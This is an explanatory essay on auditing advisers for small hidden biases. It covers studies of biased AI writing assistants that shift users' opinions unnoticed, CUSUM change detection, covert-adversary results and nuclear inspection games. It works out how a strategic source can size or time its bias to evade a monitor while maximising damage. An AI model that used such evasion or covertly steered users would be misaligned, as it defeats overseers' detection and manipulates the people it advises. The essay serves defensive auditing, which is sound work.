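Advertisements openly favour one side, and a tiny average effect on customers can determine whether an advertisement makes money. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on advertising. Each experiment compared people randomly assigned to see a firm's advertisements with a control group.

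A typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per customer. With a profit margin of 50%, it had to raise sales by 35 cents per customer to earn a 25% return. With a million customers, that would be $350,000 in extra sales and a net profit of $35,000. The average customer spent $7 during the campaign, but the standard deviation was $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. The 35-cent increase was about 0.0047 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no choice with a baseline of one half, an effect of that size would be 0.23 percentage points.

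An experiment with two million people, half of them in the control group, would detect such a campaign's effect about 95% of the time in a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 200,000 people, it would miss the effect 74% of the time. Knowing that an advertisement has some effect is less useful than knowing whether it is profitable. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from none. The median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times as large to distinguish a 10% return from none. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return is more than 100 percentage points wide.

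Comparing customers without random assignment is cheaper but can be much less accurate. In one of Lewis and Rao's examples, an advertisement pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the firm shows it to people who were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than those who don't see it, that difference is 600 times as large as the effect. Similarly, an auditor's error in the baseline can be much larger than the bias they are trying to detect.

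The effects in this study were small compared with the variation in sales, although 35 cents is a 5% increase in average sales. The advertisers wanted to measure the effects and could assign customers at random, but most still could not tell whether their advertising was worth the money. An outside auditor usually has less control. Since nobody tried to hide these effects, the experiments do not show that any source has kept a bias small to avoid detection.

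### Biased writing help that users do not notice

Researchers have studied whether people who rely on a biased AI writing assistant notice the bias. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People given an assistant that favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people without one, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

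Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) examined how this happens in *Reactive Writers*. They instructed a writing assistant to argue that social media was either good or bad, and it offered to continue the text whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. They analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 other writers while replaying their sessions. Writers often read a suggestion before they had finished thinking of their own ideas, and then developed what it proposed. Suggested topics tended to appear in the finished essays even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control and did not notice the influence.

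Warning people about a bias may not stop it from influencing them. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, in which people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with biased suggestions from an AI assistant. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's, and most did not notice the bias. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented the shift. Requarth does not report its size. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) found that telling people that AI had generated some of the statements they were judging did not change how much they agreed with the statements.

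*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports contrary evidence. In one experiment, participants judged whether images contained more dark or light cells, and an AI aid gave wrong advice on images with 60% dark cells. People with the aid misjudged about a third of those images, compared with 4% for people without it. In the second phase, the error rate was 24% for people who had used the aid without a warning, 15% for those who had been warned, and 6% for people who had never used it. Individual error rates had standard deviations of about 30 percentage points, so a study would need roughly 170 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point difference. A warning may be more useful here than in an essay because participants could check the advice against the image.

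None of these biases was small. If an assistant always argues for the same side, six suggestions are enough to reject even-handedness at the 5% level, since a balanced assistant would put all six on the same side only 3% of the time. In Bhat and colleagues' interviews, the researchers concealed the bias from the writers until the end, but they did not try to hide it from an auditor who read the suggestions. The experiments show that individual users can overlook a strong bias, so an auditor should not treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a source is fair. They do not show how much influence a source would still have if its bias were weak enough to pass a statistical test.

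## Continuous monitoring and the harm done before an alarm

An adviser may give fair answers for years and then begin to favour A, perhaps after a change of owner. An auditor who keeps a single running tally will be slow to notice, because the earlier fair answers dilute the biased ones. If a one-point bias begins after a million fair answers, the excess takes about 150,000 more answers to reach 2.8 standard deviations. An auditor who knew when the bias began could discard the earlier answers and would need only 19,600. Statisticians use the term quickest change detection for the problem of noticing a change soon after it happens, without knowing when to expect it.

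### A running sum that never falls below zero

The standard method is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) procedure, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The auditor chooses a size of bias to look for, here one point, and keeps a running sum W of the evidence for it. After each answer, the auditor divides the answer's probability from a biased adviser by its probability from an unbiased one, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to W. A recommendation of A adds 0.0198, and a recommendation of B subtracts 0.0202. If the result is negative, the auditor replaces it with zero:

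new W = max(0, old W + ln[P(answer if biased) / P(answer if unbiased)]).

The auditor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h.

Restarting the sum at zero prevents earlier fair answers from diluting the evidence of a later bias. While the adviser is fair, each answer lowers the sum by 0.0002 on average, so without restarts it would be near −200 after a million answers. A one-point bias would then raise it by only 0.0002 per answer on average, and it would take another million answers to return to zero. With restarts, W equals the strongest evidence for a bias that began at any earlier answer and has continued since, so the auditor tests every possible starting point at once while storing only one number.

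*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates CUSUM with simulated measurements with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of the measurements rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations, a shift too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised an alarm 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would have detected the change sooner but also raised a false alarm at observation 112.

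### How the threshold sets the rate of false alarms

If monitoring never ends, even a fair adviser eventually triggers an alarm by chance, as with any test that an auditor repeats indefinitely. The auditor can only choose how often this happens. Let γ (gamma) be the average time between false alarms, measured in answers, and let D be the relative entropy per answer, which is about 2ε² for a small bias. To a good approximation,

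γ = (e^h − h − 1)/D and average delay = (e^(−h) + h − 1)/D.

This delay assumes that the bias begins when W is zero, which is the worst case for the auditor. For a one-point bias, D is 0.0002.

| Average time between false alarms (γ) | Threshold (h) | Average delay | Decisions moved before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 answers | 3.19 | 11,100 answers | 111 |
| 1 million | 5.33 | 21,700 | 217 |
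| 10 million | 7.61 | 33,000 | 330 |
| 100 million | 9.90 | 44,500 | 445 |

Each tenfold increase in γ adds only about 11,000 answers to the delay. Raising the threshold makes a false alarm exponentially less likely, because a fair adviser's sum drifts downwards. The delay in detecting a biased adviser grows only in proportion to the threshold, because that adviser's sum drifts upwards.

The same formulas suggest that Xie and colleagues' example was a lucky run. For that shift, a threshold of 2 gives an average delay of up to about 230 observations, and it gives a false alarm roughly every 900 observations.

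### Lorden's result for a fixed bias

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that simple rules of this kind are nearly the best possible when false alarms are rare. Much of his early work on the subject, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, came out of collaborations with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Lorden judged a method by its average delay in the worst case, over all possible starting times and all possible observations before the change. For a fixed change, as γ grows, the shortest achievable delay approaches

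log γ / D,

where log is the natural logarithm, and CUSUM achieves it. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, later proved that Page's procedure is exactly optimal, and not only in the limit.

Lorden's formula can be far from the actual delay when the bias is small. For a one-point bias and a γ of one million, it gives a delay of 69,100 answers, about three times the 21,700 in the table. The formula omits a constant that is negligible only when log γ is very large. At that bias, the two figures come within 10% of each other only if γ exceeds 10^40 answers, and smaller biases require an even larger γ. A strategic source would choose a small bias, so an auditor who wants the worst case needs a different analysis.

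### A bias that depends on γ

*Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) provides that analysis for a source that knows γ and chooses its bias accordingly. The paper models the observations as Brownian motion, a continuous random path that typically wanders a distance of √t in t units of time. After the change, the path also drifts upwards by μ per unit of time. An adviser's answers behave almost the same way if the auditor counts each A as +1 and each B as −1. One answer then corresponds to one unit of time, and a bias of ε corresponds to a drift of 2ε.

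The relative entropy per unit of time is μ²/2. In continuous time the sum cannot jump past the threshold, so the formulas for γ and the delay become exact:

γ = (2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1) and average delay = (2/μ²)(e^(−h) + h − 1).

Ramtin and colleagues call a source covert if its average delay grows in proportion to γ. A covert source may still trigger an alarm, but only at a rate comparable to that of false alarms. They define damage as the drift multiplied by the average delay, which is the total movement the source adds before the alarm. For the adviser, this is the average increase in A's lead over B, or twice the number of decisions moved.

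The delay follows one of three patterns as γ increases:

- If γμ² grows without limit, the delay approaches (2/μ²) log(γμ²), a vanishing share of γ. The source is not covert.
- If γμ² approaches a positive constant, the delay approaches a fixed share of γ. When the constant is 1, the share is 56%.
- If γμ² approaches zero, the delay approaches γ itself, and the detector is no better than one that raises alarms at random.

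For a γ of one million, the exact formulas give the following results.

| Drift (μ) | Adviser's bias | Average delay | Damage | Decisions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 points | 1,500 | 150 | 75 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 points | 60,500 | 605 | 303 |
| 0.0033 | 0.16 points | 233,000 | 768 | 384 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 points | 564,000 | 564 | 282 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 points | 937,000 | 94 | 47 |

Damage peaks at an intermediate drift because two limits apply. When the drift μ is large, the delay is roughly proportional to 1/μ², so damage is roughly proportional to 1/μ and a smaller drift does more damage. When the drift is small, the delay cannot exceed γ, because the detector raises an alarm that often even without a bias. Damage is then at most μγ, which falls as the drift shrinks. The two limits cross at μ = 1/√γ, where both equal √γ. The logarithm in the first limit is small near this crossing point,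 so peak damage still grows in proportion to √γ.

This argument gives only the order of magnitude. The exact formulas put the most damaging drift at 3.29/√γ, where the damage is 0.768√γ. Ramtin and colleagues compare drifts of the form 1/γ^δ and conclude that for large γ the damage is greatest at δ = 1/2, which is a drift of 0.001 when γ is one million. Their plots also show that at finite γ the peak lies at a somewhat larger drift, as in the table.

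### From a continuous path to separate answers

An adviser's answers arrive one at a time, so the sum can overshoot the threshold, and the formulas are no longer exact. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026), the same team proved that the formulas become exact in the limit if the average overshoot shrinks to zero as the biased distribution approaches the baseline. They devote much of the paper to verifying this condition for normal and exponential observations, but it is easy to check for the adviser, because one answer can raise the sum by at most ln(1 + 2ε), which is nearly zero when the bias is small.

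The three patterns then depend on γD instead of γμ². For an adviser, the worst case is a bias of about 1.65/√γ, which moves 0.384√γ decisions on average before an alarm. The limit on what a source can hide from a single audit has the same square root, with the number of answers audited in place of γ.

The result also applies to a source that changes the variance of the observations instead of their average, as a hidden radio signal does. The greatest total increase in variance before an alarm again grows with √γ. For the radio signal, this total is the energy the sender can use before the observer reacts.

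### Half the damage for four times the false alarms

The worst-case damage grows with √γ, so an auditor who wants to halve it must divide γ by four and accept four times as many false alarms. Suppose the adviser gives 10 million answers a year. With a γ of one million, a fair adviser triggers about ten false alarms a year, and the most damaging source moves 384 decisions before an alarm. Halving that damage to 192 decisions raises the false alarms to about 40 a year, and halving it again to 96 raises them to about 160.

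Making false alarms rarer adds much less harm if the bias is fixed than if the source can adjust it. Raising γ from one million to 100 million roughly doubles the number of decisions that a one-point bias moves, from 217 to 445. A source that adjusts its bias to the new γ could move 3,841, ten times as many as it could at the old γ.

A few hundred decisions can still matter in close votes. If the answers were votes in successive, evenly split elections of 10,000 people, a bias of 0.16 points would raise A's chance of winning each one from 50% to 63%. With a γ of one million, about 23 elections would pass before the alarm.

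These figures apply when the auditor watches only for a lean towards A. To watch for a lean in either direction, the auditor runs two sums and must double γ for each to keep the total number of false alarms the same. That raises the worst case by a factor of up to √2, to about 543 decisions.

They also count only the decisions moved before the first alarm, but the bias can continue while the auditor checks whether the alarm was false. At a bias of 0.16 points, alarms are only about four times as frequent as with a fair adviser, so one alarm is weak evidence. Confirming a bias of that size with a fresh sample would take about 570,000 answers, even in a one-sided test. If the adviser stayed in use during that test, the bias would move another 940 decisions, more than twice the 384 moved before the alarm. An auditor can keep the total near 384 only by suspending the adviser at each alarm or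 by having a quicker way to check the alarm.

### A detector tuned to the wrong bias

The damage figures assume that the auditor has tuned the detector to the source's actual drift, which a strategic source would not reveal. If the detector is tuned to a drift of m and the true drift is μ, the average delay becomes

2(e^(−kh) + kh − 1)/(m²k²), where k = 2μ/m − 1.

When the two drifts match, k is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With a γ of one million, a detector tuned to a drift of 0.1 takes about 361,000 units of time to catch a drift of 0.008. The damage is about 2,890, nearly four times the maximum of 768 for a matched detector. With a mismatch, the worst-case damage can also grow faster than the square root of γ. If γ rises to ten million and the tuning stays at 0.1, the worst-case damage rises about sevenfold, to about 21,000, compared with a factor of 3.2 under square-root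 growth.

The auditor can restore the limit by tuning the detector to the most damaging drift, 3.29/√γ. By the same formula, the average damage from any constant drift is then at most 0.768√γ. However, the detector responds more slowly to obvious changes. With a γ of one million, it takes about 6,600 units to detect a drift of 0.1, compared with 1,500 for a detector tuned to that drift, but the damage is still only 658.

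Other methods avoid choosing a single drift. Lorden and Pollak (2005) study how to respond quickly to a broad range of possible changes. They start from the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, which sums the likelihood ratios for all possible starting dates, whereas CUSUM uses only the largest.

These figures also depend on the bias being constant. A source that could see the running sum could do more damage by timing its bias to the moments when the sum is at zero and the restart discards evidence. Auditors can guard against this by keeping the sum private and also keeping an ordinary tally that never restarts.

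### Uncertain baselines and correlated answers

An uncertain baseline does more harm than poor tuning. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) considers an auditor who knows only that the fair distribution belongs to some class, such as all distributions with a mean below some limit. The detector must keep false alarms rare for every member of the class. The paper proves that, as γ grows, the delay is at least log γ divided by the relative entropy between the biased distribution and the closest distribution in the class. It also constructs a detector that achieves this bound when the observations are bounded and the class limits their mean.

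Suppose the fair rate could be as high as 51% and the source recommends A 52% of the time. The relative entropy from 51% is a quarter of that from 50%, so the bound on the delay is four times as long. The limit on false alarms also covers a source that stays at or below 51%, so its average time to an alarm is at least γ. If the fair rate is really 50%, a bias of just under one point moves nearly 10,000 decisions in a million answers, instead of 384. This damage is far larger, but halving it takes only twice as many false alarms, because it grows in proportion to γ.

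Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, fixes the delay that an auditor can tolerate in detecting a given change and then makes false alarms as rare as possible, whereas the usual approach fixes the rate of false alarms first. Mei's approach suits an auditor who knows how much damage is acceptable but cannot name a single rate that counts as fair.

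Correlated answers are less of a problem if the auditor models the correlation. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, describes his 1998 extension of Lorden's theory to dependent observations. In this version, each step of the sum uses the probability of the new observation given all the earlier ones. Under certain conditions, CUSUM still achieves the shortest possible delay as γ grows.

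An auditor who ignores the correlation gets many more false alarms. With 20 answers in a row on each topic and a correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier example, a detector tuned to a one-point bias and set for one false alarm per million answers would produce one about every 114,000 answers. Correcting for the correlation restores the intended rate but raises the worst case from 384 decisions to about 536.

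### Harm that is not proportional to the bias

The square-root growth also depends on how harm grows with the size of the bias. In discrete time, Ramtin and colleagues let the harm per observation be D^ρ, where the exponent ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1. The worst-case damage then grows as γ^(1−ρ). The bias is proportional to the square root of D, so if harm is proportional to the bias, ρ is 1/2 and the damage grows as √γ. If harm rises more slowly than the bias, ρ is smaller and the damage grows faster with γ. With ρ = 1/4, for example, the damage grows as γ^(3/4), and halving it requires about 2.5 times as many false alarms.

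Harm may instead rise with the square of the bias, as when customers barely notice small distortions but large ones do them serious damage. The harm before an alarm is then μ² times the delay. With a γ of one million, this is about 15 for a drift of 0.1 but only 0.56 for a drift of 0.001. A source therefore gains nothing by shrinking its bias, and for biases up to any fixed size, the worst-case harm grows only with the logarithm of γ.

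## Inspection as a game: the case of nuclear material accounting

A strategic source can adjust its bias to the auditor's test, and the auditor can choose the test with this in mind. Game theory studies such decisions, in which each side's best choice depends on the other's. Its most detailed application to small hidden losses is nuclear material accounting, where inspectors check whether anyone has removed plutonium or uranium from a plant whose measurements are never exact.

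### Material unaccounted for

A plant operator measures the material on site at the start of an inventory period, records everything that enters or leaves, and measures again at the end. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, define the material unaccounted for (MUF) as the difference between the amount that should be there and the amount measured:

MUF = opening inventory + net inflow − closing inventory.

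If no material were missing and every measurement were perfect, the MUF would be zero. Measurement errors scatter it around zero even when nothing is missing. If the errors are independent, the variance of the MUF is the sum of the variances of its three terms. The test is one-sided because only missing material matters. The inspector raises an alarm if the MUF exceeds a threshold, which is 1.645σ for a 5% false-alarm rate, where σ is the standard deviation of the MUF.

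If someone removes an amount M, the MUF scatters around M instead of zero, and the power of the test is Φ(M/σ − 1.645). For 95% power, M must be another 1.645σ above the threshold, or 3.29σ in all. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes a formula that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used on this basis:

smallest loss expected to be detected = 3.29 × relative measurement error × throughput,

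where throughput is the amount of plutonium the plant processes between two physical inventories.

### 246 kilograms against a goal of 8

The IAEA aims to detect within a month the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium, which it treats as potentially enough for a bomb. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the formula to Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman reports that Miller assumed a measurement error of 1% and one physical inventory a year, and found a detection limit of 246 kg, about 30 times the IAEA's goal.

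Miller's result implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year and a standard deviation of 75 kg. A loss of 8 kg is about a tenth of that standard deviation, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect it only 6% of the time. Lyman argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airport security does, but this would hardly help with a loss this small, because the chance of detection can exceed the false-alarm rate by only about four percentage points at any threshold. Detecting an 8 kg loss 95% of the time in an annual balance would require a measurement error of about 0.03%.

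In Miller's calculation the error grows in proportion to throughput, whereas the error in a tally of answers grows with the square root of the number of answers. The detection limit therefore stays at 3.3% of the plutonium processed, much as an uncertain baseline limits how small a bias an audit of advice can detect. Monthly inventories would reduce the limit to about 20 kg per balance, but a thief could take slightly less than that every month and stay below the limit. For the year's total, the limit would be about 71 kg if errors were independent from month to month, but still 246 kg if the same calibration error persisted all year.

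Rokkasho has yet to open. Construction began in 1993 with a target of 1997, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023). By May 2026 the operator had postponed completion 27 times, and Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reports the local governor's view that the plant would also miss the current March 2027 deadline. The plant was still unfinished in September, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

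According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the operator plans, as of January 2026, to produce 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year by fiscal 2030. At that output, with a 1% error and annual inventories, the detection limit would be 105 kg. The 1% is the IAEA's value from around 1990. Any improvement since then would lower the limit in proportion, but even a 0.1% error would leave it at 10.5 kg.

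The IAEA once relaxed its 8 kg goal to whatever a plant's measurements could achieve, but Lyman did not find this relaxed standard in the agency's criteria from 1991 onwards. He notes that some people see its removal as a tightening of the rules, and suggests that it may also have hidden how poorly the accounts performed.

### Losses that took months or years to explain

At the Thorp reprocessing plant in Sellafield, England, a pipe leading to one of the tanks used for accounting began to leak in 2004. The leak released 83 cubic metres of solution containing about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. Nobody noticed for eight months, and several safety indicators were not working. The first warning came in March 2005, when the safeguards department found a discrepancy between the amounts shipped to the plant and the amounts received there. Staff confirmed the leak a month later.

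Nobody chose the size or timing of this loss to avoid detection, so the case is evidence about accidents, not theft. The delay is roughly what one would expect from infrequent balances. With Miller's figures for Rokkasho, an annual balance would detect a 190 kg loss about 81% of the time, but only after the year-end inventory. Thorp's owner said afterwards that the plant's accounts were not designed to track material in near real time. Lyman points out that in 2001 company and European officials had described a near-real-time system at Thorp as fully operational.

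An alarm can also take years to resolve. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and the MUF had reached about 69 kg by 1994. Instruments could measure the stuck powder only to within about 15%, or 10 kg, which was too imprecise to rule out a loss of 8 kg. The operator at first refused to cut open the equipment, but eventually spent $100 million cleaning and replacing it. In November 1996, the operator announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

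### The operator and the inspector

Avenhaus and Zamir model a contest between a plant operator and an inspector. The operator either complies or removes a fixed amount of material, and chooses how to divide the removal among several inventory periods. In the simplest version, the operator chooses a plan at the start, and the inspector sees the MUF for every period before deciding whether to raise an alarm. The operator gains nothing and the inspector loses nothing if less than the fixed amount is removed, and removing more does not change the gain or loss.

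The table gives the inspector's payoff first and the operator's second.

| | Operator complies | Operator violates |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Alarm | −e, −h | −a, −b |

The values a, b, e and h are all positive. An undetected violation is the inspector's worst outcome, so e and a are less than 1. The penalty for a detected violation, b, is larger than h, the operator's loss from a false alarm. Avenhaus and Zamir add that a true alarm may be worse for the inspector than a false one, because it means safeguards failed to prevent a violation.

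Both sides lose from a false alarm, so their interests are not completely opposed. However, once the operator has decided to violate and the inspector has fixed a false-alarm rate, the inspector wants only to raise the chance of detection and the operator only to lower it. Avenhaus and Zamir therefore solve the game in two parts. They first solve a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, to find the inspector's test and how the operator divides the removal. They then solve a game that is not zero-sum to find the false-alarm rate and the probability of violation.

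### Why the inspector adds up the discrepancies

With normally distributed errors, the inspector's best test is to add up the MUFs for all periods and raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. This is the CUMUF (cumulative MUF) test. Unlike CUSUM, it never resets to zero, so it is like an auditor's ordinary running total.

If the operator removes M in total, the sum has an expected value of M and the same scatter however the operator divides the removal. The chance of detection is therefore the same for every division.

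No other test would do better than the plain sum of the MUFs. The best test against a known plan weights each period's MUF according to the plan and the measurement errors. The operator can make these weights equal by removing material in each period in proportion to the covariance between that period's MUF and the total. The plain sum is then the best test, so neither side can gain by changing its choice. If the errors are independent, this means removing material in proportion to the variance of each period's MUF. A strategic adviser follows the same rule when it divides its bias among questions in proportion to p(1 − p).

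For example, suppose a plant calculates twelve monthly balances, each with an independent error of 10 kg, and the operator removes 120 kg during the year. Both tests below have a 5% false-alarm rate over the whole year.

| Test | 120 kg in one month | 10 kg every month |
|---|---|---|
| Each month separately | almost 100% detected | 47% detected |
| Sum of all twelve months | 97% detected | 97% detected |

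The monthly test misses small removals because its threshold is 26 kg. Splitting the removal into smaller amounts does not by itself help the operator evade a test on the sum, but taking longer does, because each additional month adds measurement error to the total. If the operator spread the same 120 kg over two years, the chance of detection would fall to 79%.

Adding up the MUFs also removes some measurement errors. The closing inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next, so if the operator measures it 5 kg too high, the first MUF is 5 kg too low, the next is 5 kg too high, and the errors cancel in the sum. When an auditor asks an adviser several questions on one topic, the errors in the answers tend to be in the same direction, so they don't cancel.

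### Why some violation remains in equilibrium

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. If the operator always complied, every alarm would be false, so the inspector would do best never to raise one, and the operator could then violate safely. If the operator always violated, the inspector would always raise an alarm, and the operator would do better to comply. In equilibrium, therefore, the operator violates with a probability between 0 and 1.

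An operator will mix the two only if they pay equally well. Complying costs h times the false-alarm rate on average. Violating gains 1 if the inspector misses it and costs b if not. Setting the two expected payoffs equal gives

miss rate = (b − h × false-alarm rate) / (1 + b).

The best test also links the two error rates, because lowering the threshold causes more false alarms and fewer misses. Only one threshold satisfies both conditions.

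The probability of violation, q, must in turn make that threshold the inspector's best choice. Let s be the reduction in the miss rate for each unit of increase in the false-alarm rate. The benefit of a slightly lower threshold is then proportional to q(1 − a)s and its cost to (1 − q)e. The two are equal when

q = e / [e + (1 − a)s].

The following example uses invented payoffs of b = 4, h = 1, a = 0.5 and e = 0.1.

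| Removal, in standard deviations of the total MUF | False-alarm rate | Chance of detecting a violation | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.107 (8 kg at Rokkasho, on Miller's figures) | 21% | 24% | 16% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 21% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 20% | 0.5% |

The chance of detection stays near 20% because the penalty is four times the gain, and a one-in-five chance of losing 4 balances a four-in-five chance of gaining 1. Better measurement hardly changes this chance, but it lets the inspector make violation unattractive with far fewer false alarms, and violations become rarer. The probability of violation can describe an operator who decides at random, or it can represent how likely the inspector should consider a violation.

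### Penalties and deterrence

Avenhaus and Zamir calculated the effect of different penalties in a game with two inventory periods. The operator removes a total amount equal to one standard deviation of a single period's MUF. The inspector loses 0.8 and the operator loses b for any alarm, true or false.

| Penalty (b) | Probability of violation | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Probability of an undetected violation |
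|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 87% | 50% | 14% | 12% |
| 1.2 | 70% | 16% | 46% | 32% |
| 2.8 | 54% | 5% | 70% | 38% |
| 6.0 | 41% | 2% | 84% | 35% |

Harsher penalties make violations less frequent, but undetected violations at first become more frequent. Because the penalty itself discourages the operator, the inspector raises fewer alarms, and a larger share of violations goes undetected. Between the first and last rows, both sides' average payoffs improve. The inspector gains mainly because true alarms, each of which also loses it 0.8, become much rarer. For an operator who complies, the expected loss from false alarms falls from 0.20 to 0.10, because their rate falls by a larger factor than the penalty rises. Violating gives the same average payoff as complying. The probabilities of violation are high because the example uses a small removal and an inspector who loses a lot from each alarm,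 so they are not estimates for real plants.

With b at 1.2, if the inspector's own loss from raising an alarm increases from 0.1 to 0.9, the probability of violation rises from 6% to 84%, while the false-alarm rate stays close to 16%. Lyman complains that the IAEA is reluctant to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations. In the model, an operator who knows of such reluctance violates more often.

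An inspector can do better by committing to a test in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir had earlier proved that in the only equilibrium of such a game the operator complies, although the operator would do equally well by violating. Lowering the alarm threshold slightly makes compliance strictly better. The commitment has to be binding because, if the operator is sure to comply, every alarm is false and the inspector would be tempted to stop raising alarms.

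Announcing a fixed threshold can be a mistake if the operator can choose how much to take. Siri, Ruderman and Dresher (1978), in *The Application of Game Theory to Nuclear Material Accounting*, warn that a thief could exploit a threshold set before the inventory. American plants at the time had to shut down if the material unaccounted for (MUF) exceeded twice its permitted error limit, which was two standard deviations. A plant whose errors were at the limit would therefore detect a loss of four standard deviations only half the time. Siri and colleagues recommend drawing the threshold at random from a calculated distribution. An inspector could still commit to this policy by publishing the distribution and keeping each draw secret.

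### When early detection matters and the operator can stop

The CUMUF test is run only after the last period, when it may be too late to recover the material. Avenhaus and Zamir therefore extend the two-period game. The inspector suffers an extra loss of d times the amount removed in the first period, and can raise an alarm after either period. The operator also sees the first MUF and can then stop the removal.

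They prove that in equilibrium both sides use thresholds. The inspector raises an alarm in the second period if that period's MUF exceeds a limit, and a higher first MUF lowers the limit. The operator stops taking material if the first MUF is too high, but this threshold is higher if the operator has already taken more, because there is less left to take.

The full equations were too complex to solve exactly, so Avenhaus and Zamir calculated an equilibrium in which the operator has only one plan for violating. They conjecture, but do not prove, that equilibria take this form. The figures below are for b = 2.

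| Extra loss per unit removed early (d) | First-period alarm threshold | Share removed in first period | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.28 | 50% | 8% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 2.27 | 44% | 9% | 61% |
| 0.6 | 1.72 | 32% | 11% | 60% |

As early detection becomes more important, the inspector lowers the first threshold (given here in standard deviations) and the operator postpones more of the removal. The second test also gives the first MUF less weight, so it no longer simply adds the MUFs. The overall error rates change much less than the plans do. In this equilibrium the operator never chooses to stop, because a first MUF high enough to make stopping worthwhile would already have triggered an alarm.

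### Where biased advice differs

An auditor who counts all of an adviser's recommendations uses the same kind of test as an inspector who adds up the MUFs. The expected excess of A equals the total number of answers shifted, however the adviser divides the bias among them. Threatened penalties and committed audits also apply to advisers, but the analogy has three weaknesses.

The most important difference is the baseline. Conservation of matter guarantees that a plant that diverted nothing would have a MUF of zero if it measured everything correctly, whatever it produces. No such law determines how often a fair adviser would recommend A, and experts may disagree about the rate. Even for plutonium, applying the law can be hard. Lyman describes another plant at Tokai where the cumulative gap between the plutonium shipped and received reached 206 kg. Japan later attributed 147 kg to waste, fuel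 cladding and radioactive decay. There was still a true answer to where the plutonium went, but a dispute about fair advice may not have one.

The game also assumes that removing less than a fixed amount of material is worthless. But an adviser can gain a little from every decision it shifts, so it can reduce its bias to a level the audit is unlikely to detect, instead of choosing between a full violation and none.

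Finally, Avenhaus and Zamir assume that an investigation after an alarm reveals what the operator did. The factory at Tokai could dismantle its equipment and look for the missing powder. An auditor may have no comparable way to investigate, and may then have to penalise honest and biased advisers alike whenever the test raises an alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a bias at the 10-point limit raises the chance of an alarm only to 7.4%. Deterring that bias would require a penalty of about 38 times what the adviser gains if it goes undetected, and an honest adviser would be penalised in one audit out of twenty. If the auditor could verify each alarm and penalise only biased advisers, a penalty of about 12.5 times the gain would be enough.

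## Biased advice from a source with a reputation to keep

Any reader can stop listening to an adviser, though few can impose a fixed penalty. An adviser who wants to favour A therefore has to weigh each biased recommendation against the trust they may lose by making it. Most readers start with some suspicion and revise it after each answer, rather than running a formal test.

### 23,000 answers to reach even odds

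Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the adviser has a one-point bias towards A, and otherwise takes the adviser to be fair. In logarithms, the odds of bias start at ln(1/99), or −4.6, and stand at zero when bias and fairness are equally likely. If the adviser has the bias, each answer raises the log-odds on average by the relative entropy, 0.0002. The reader therefore needs about 4.6/0.0002, or 23,000 answers, to reach even odds. For an initial suspicion of p, the number is

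n ≈ ln[(1 − p)/p] / (2ε²).

| Initial suspicion | 5-point bias | 1-point bias | 0.1-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 440 answers | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1% | 920 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |
| 0.1% | 1,380 | 34,500 | 3.5 million |

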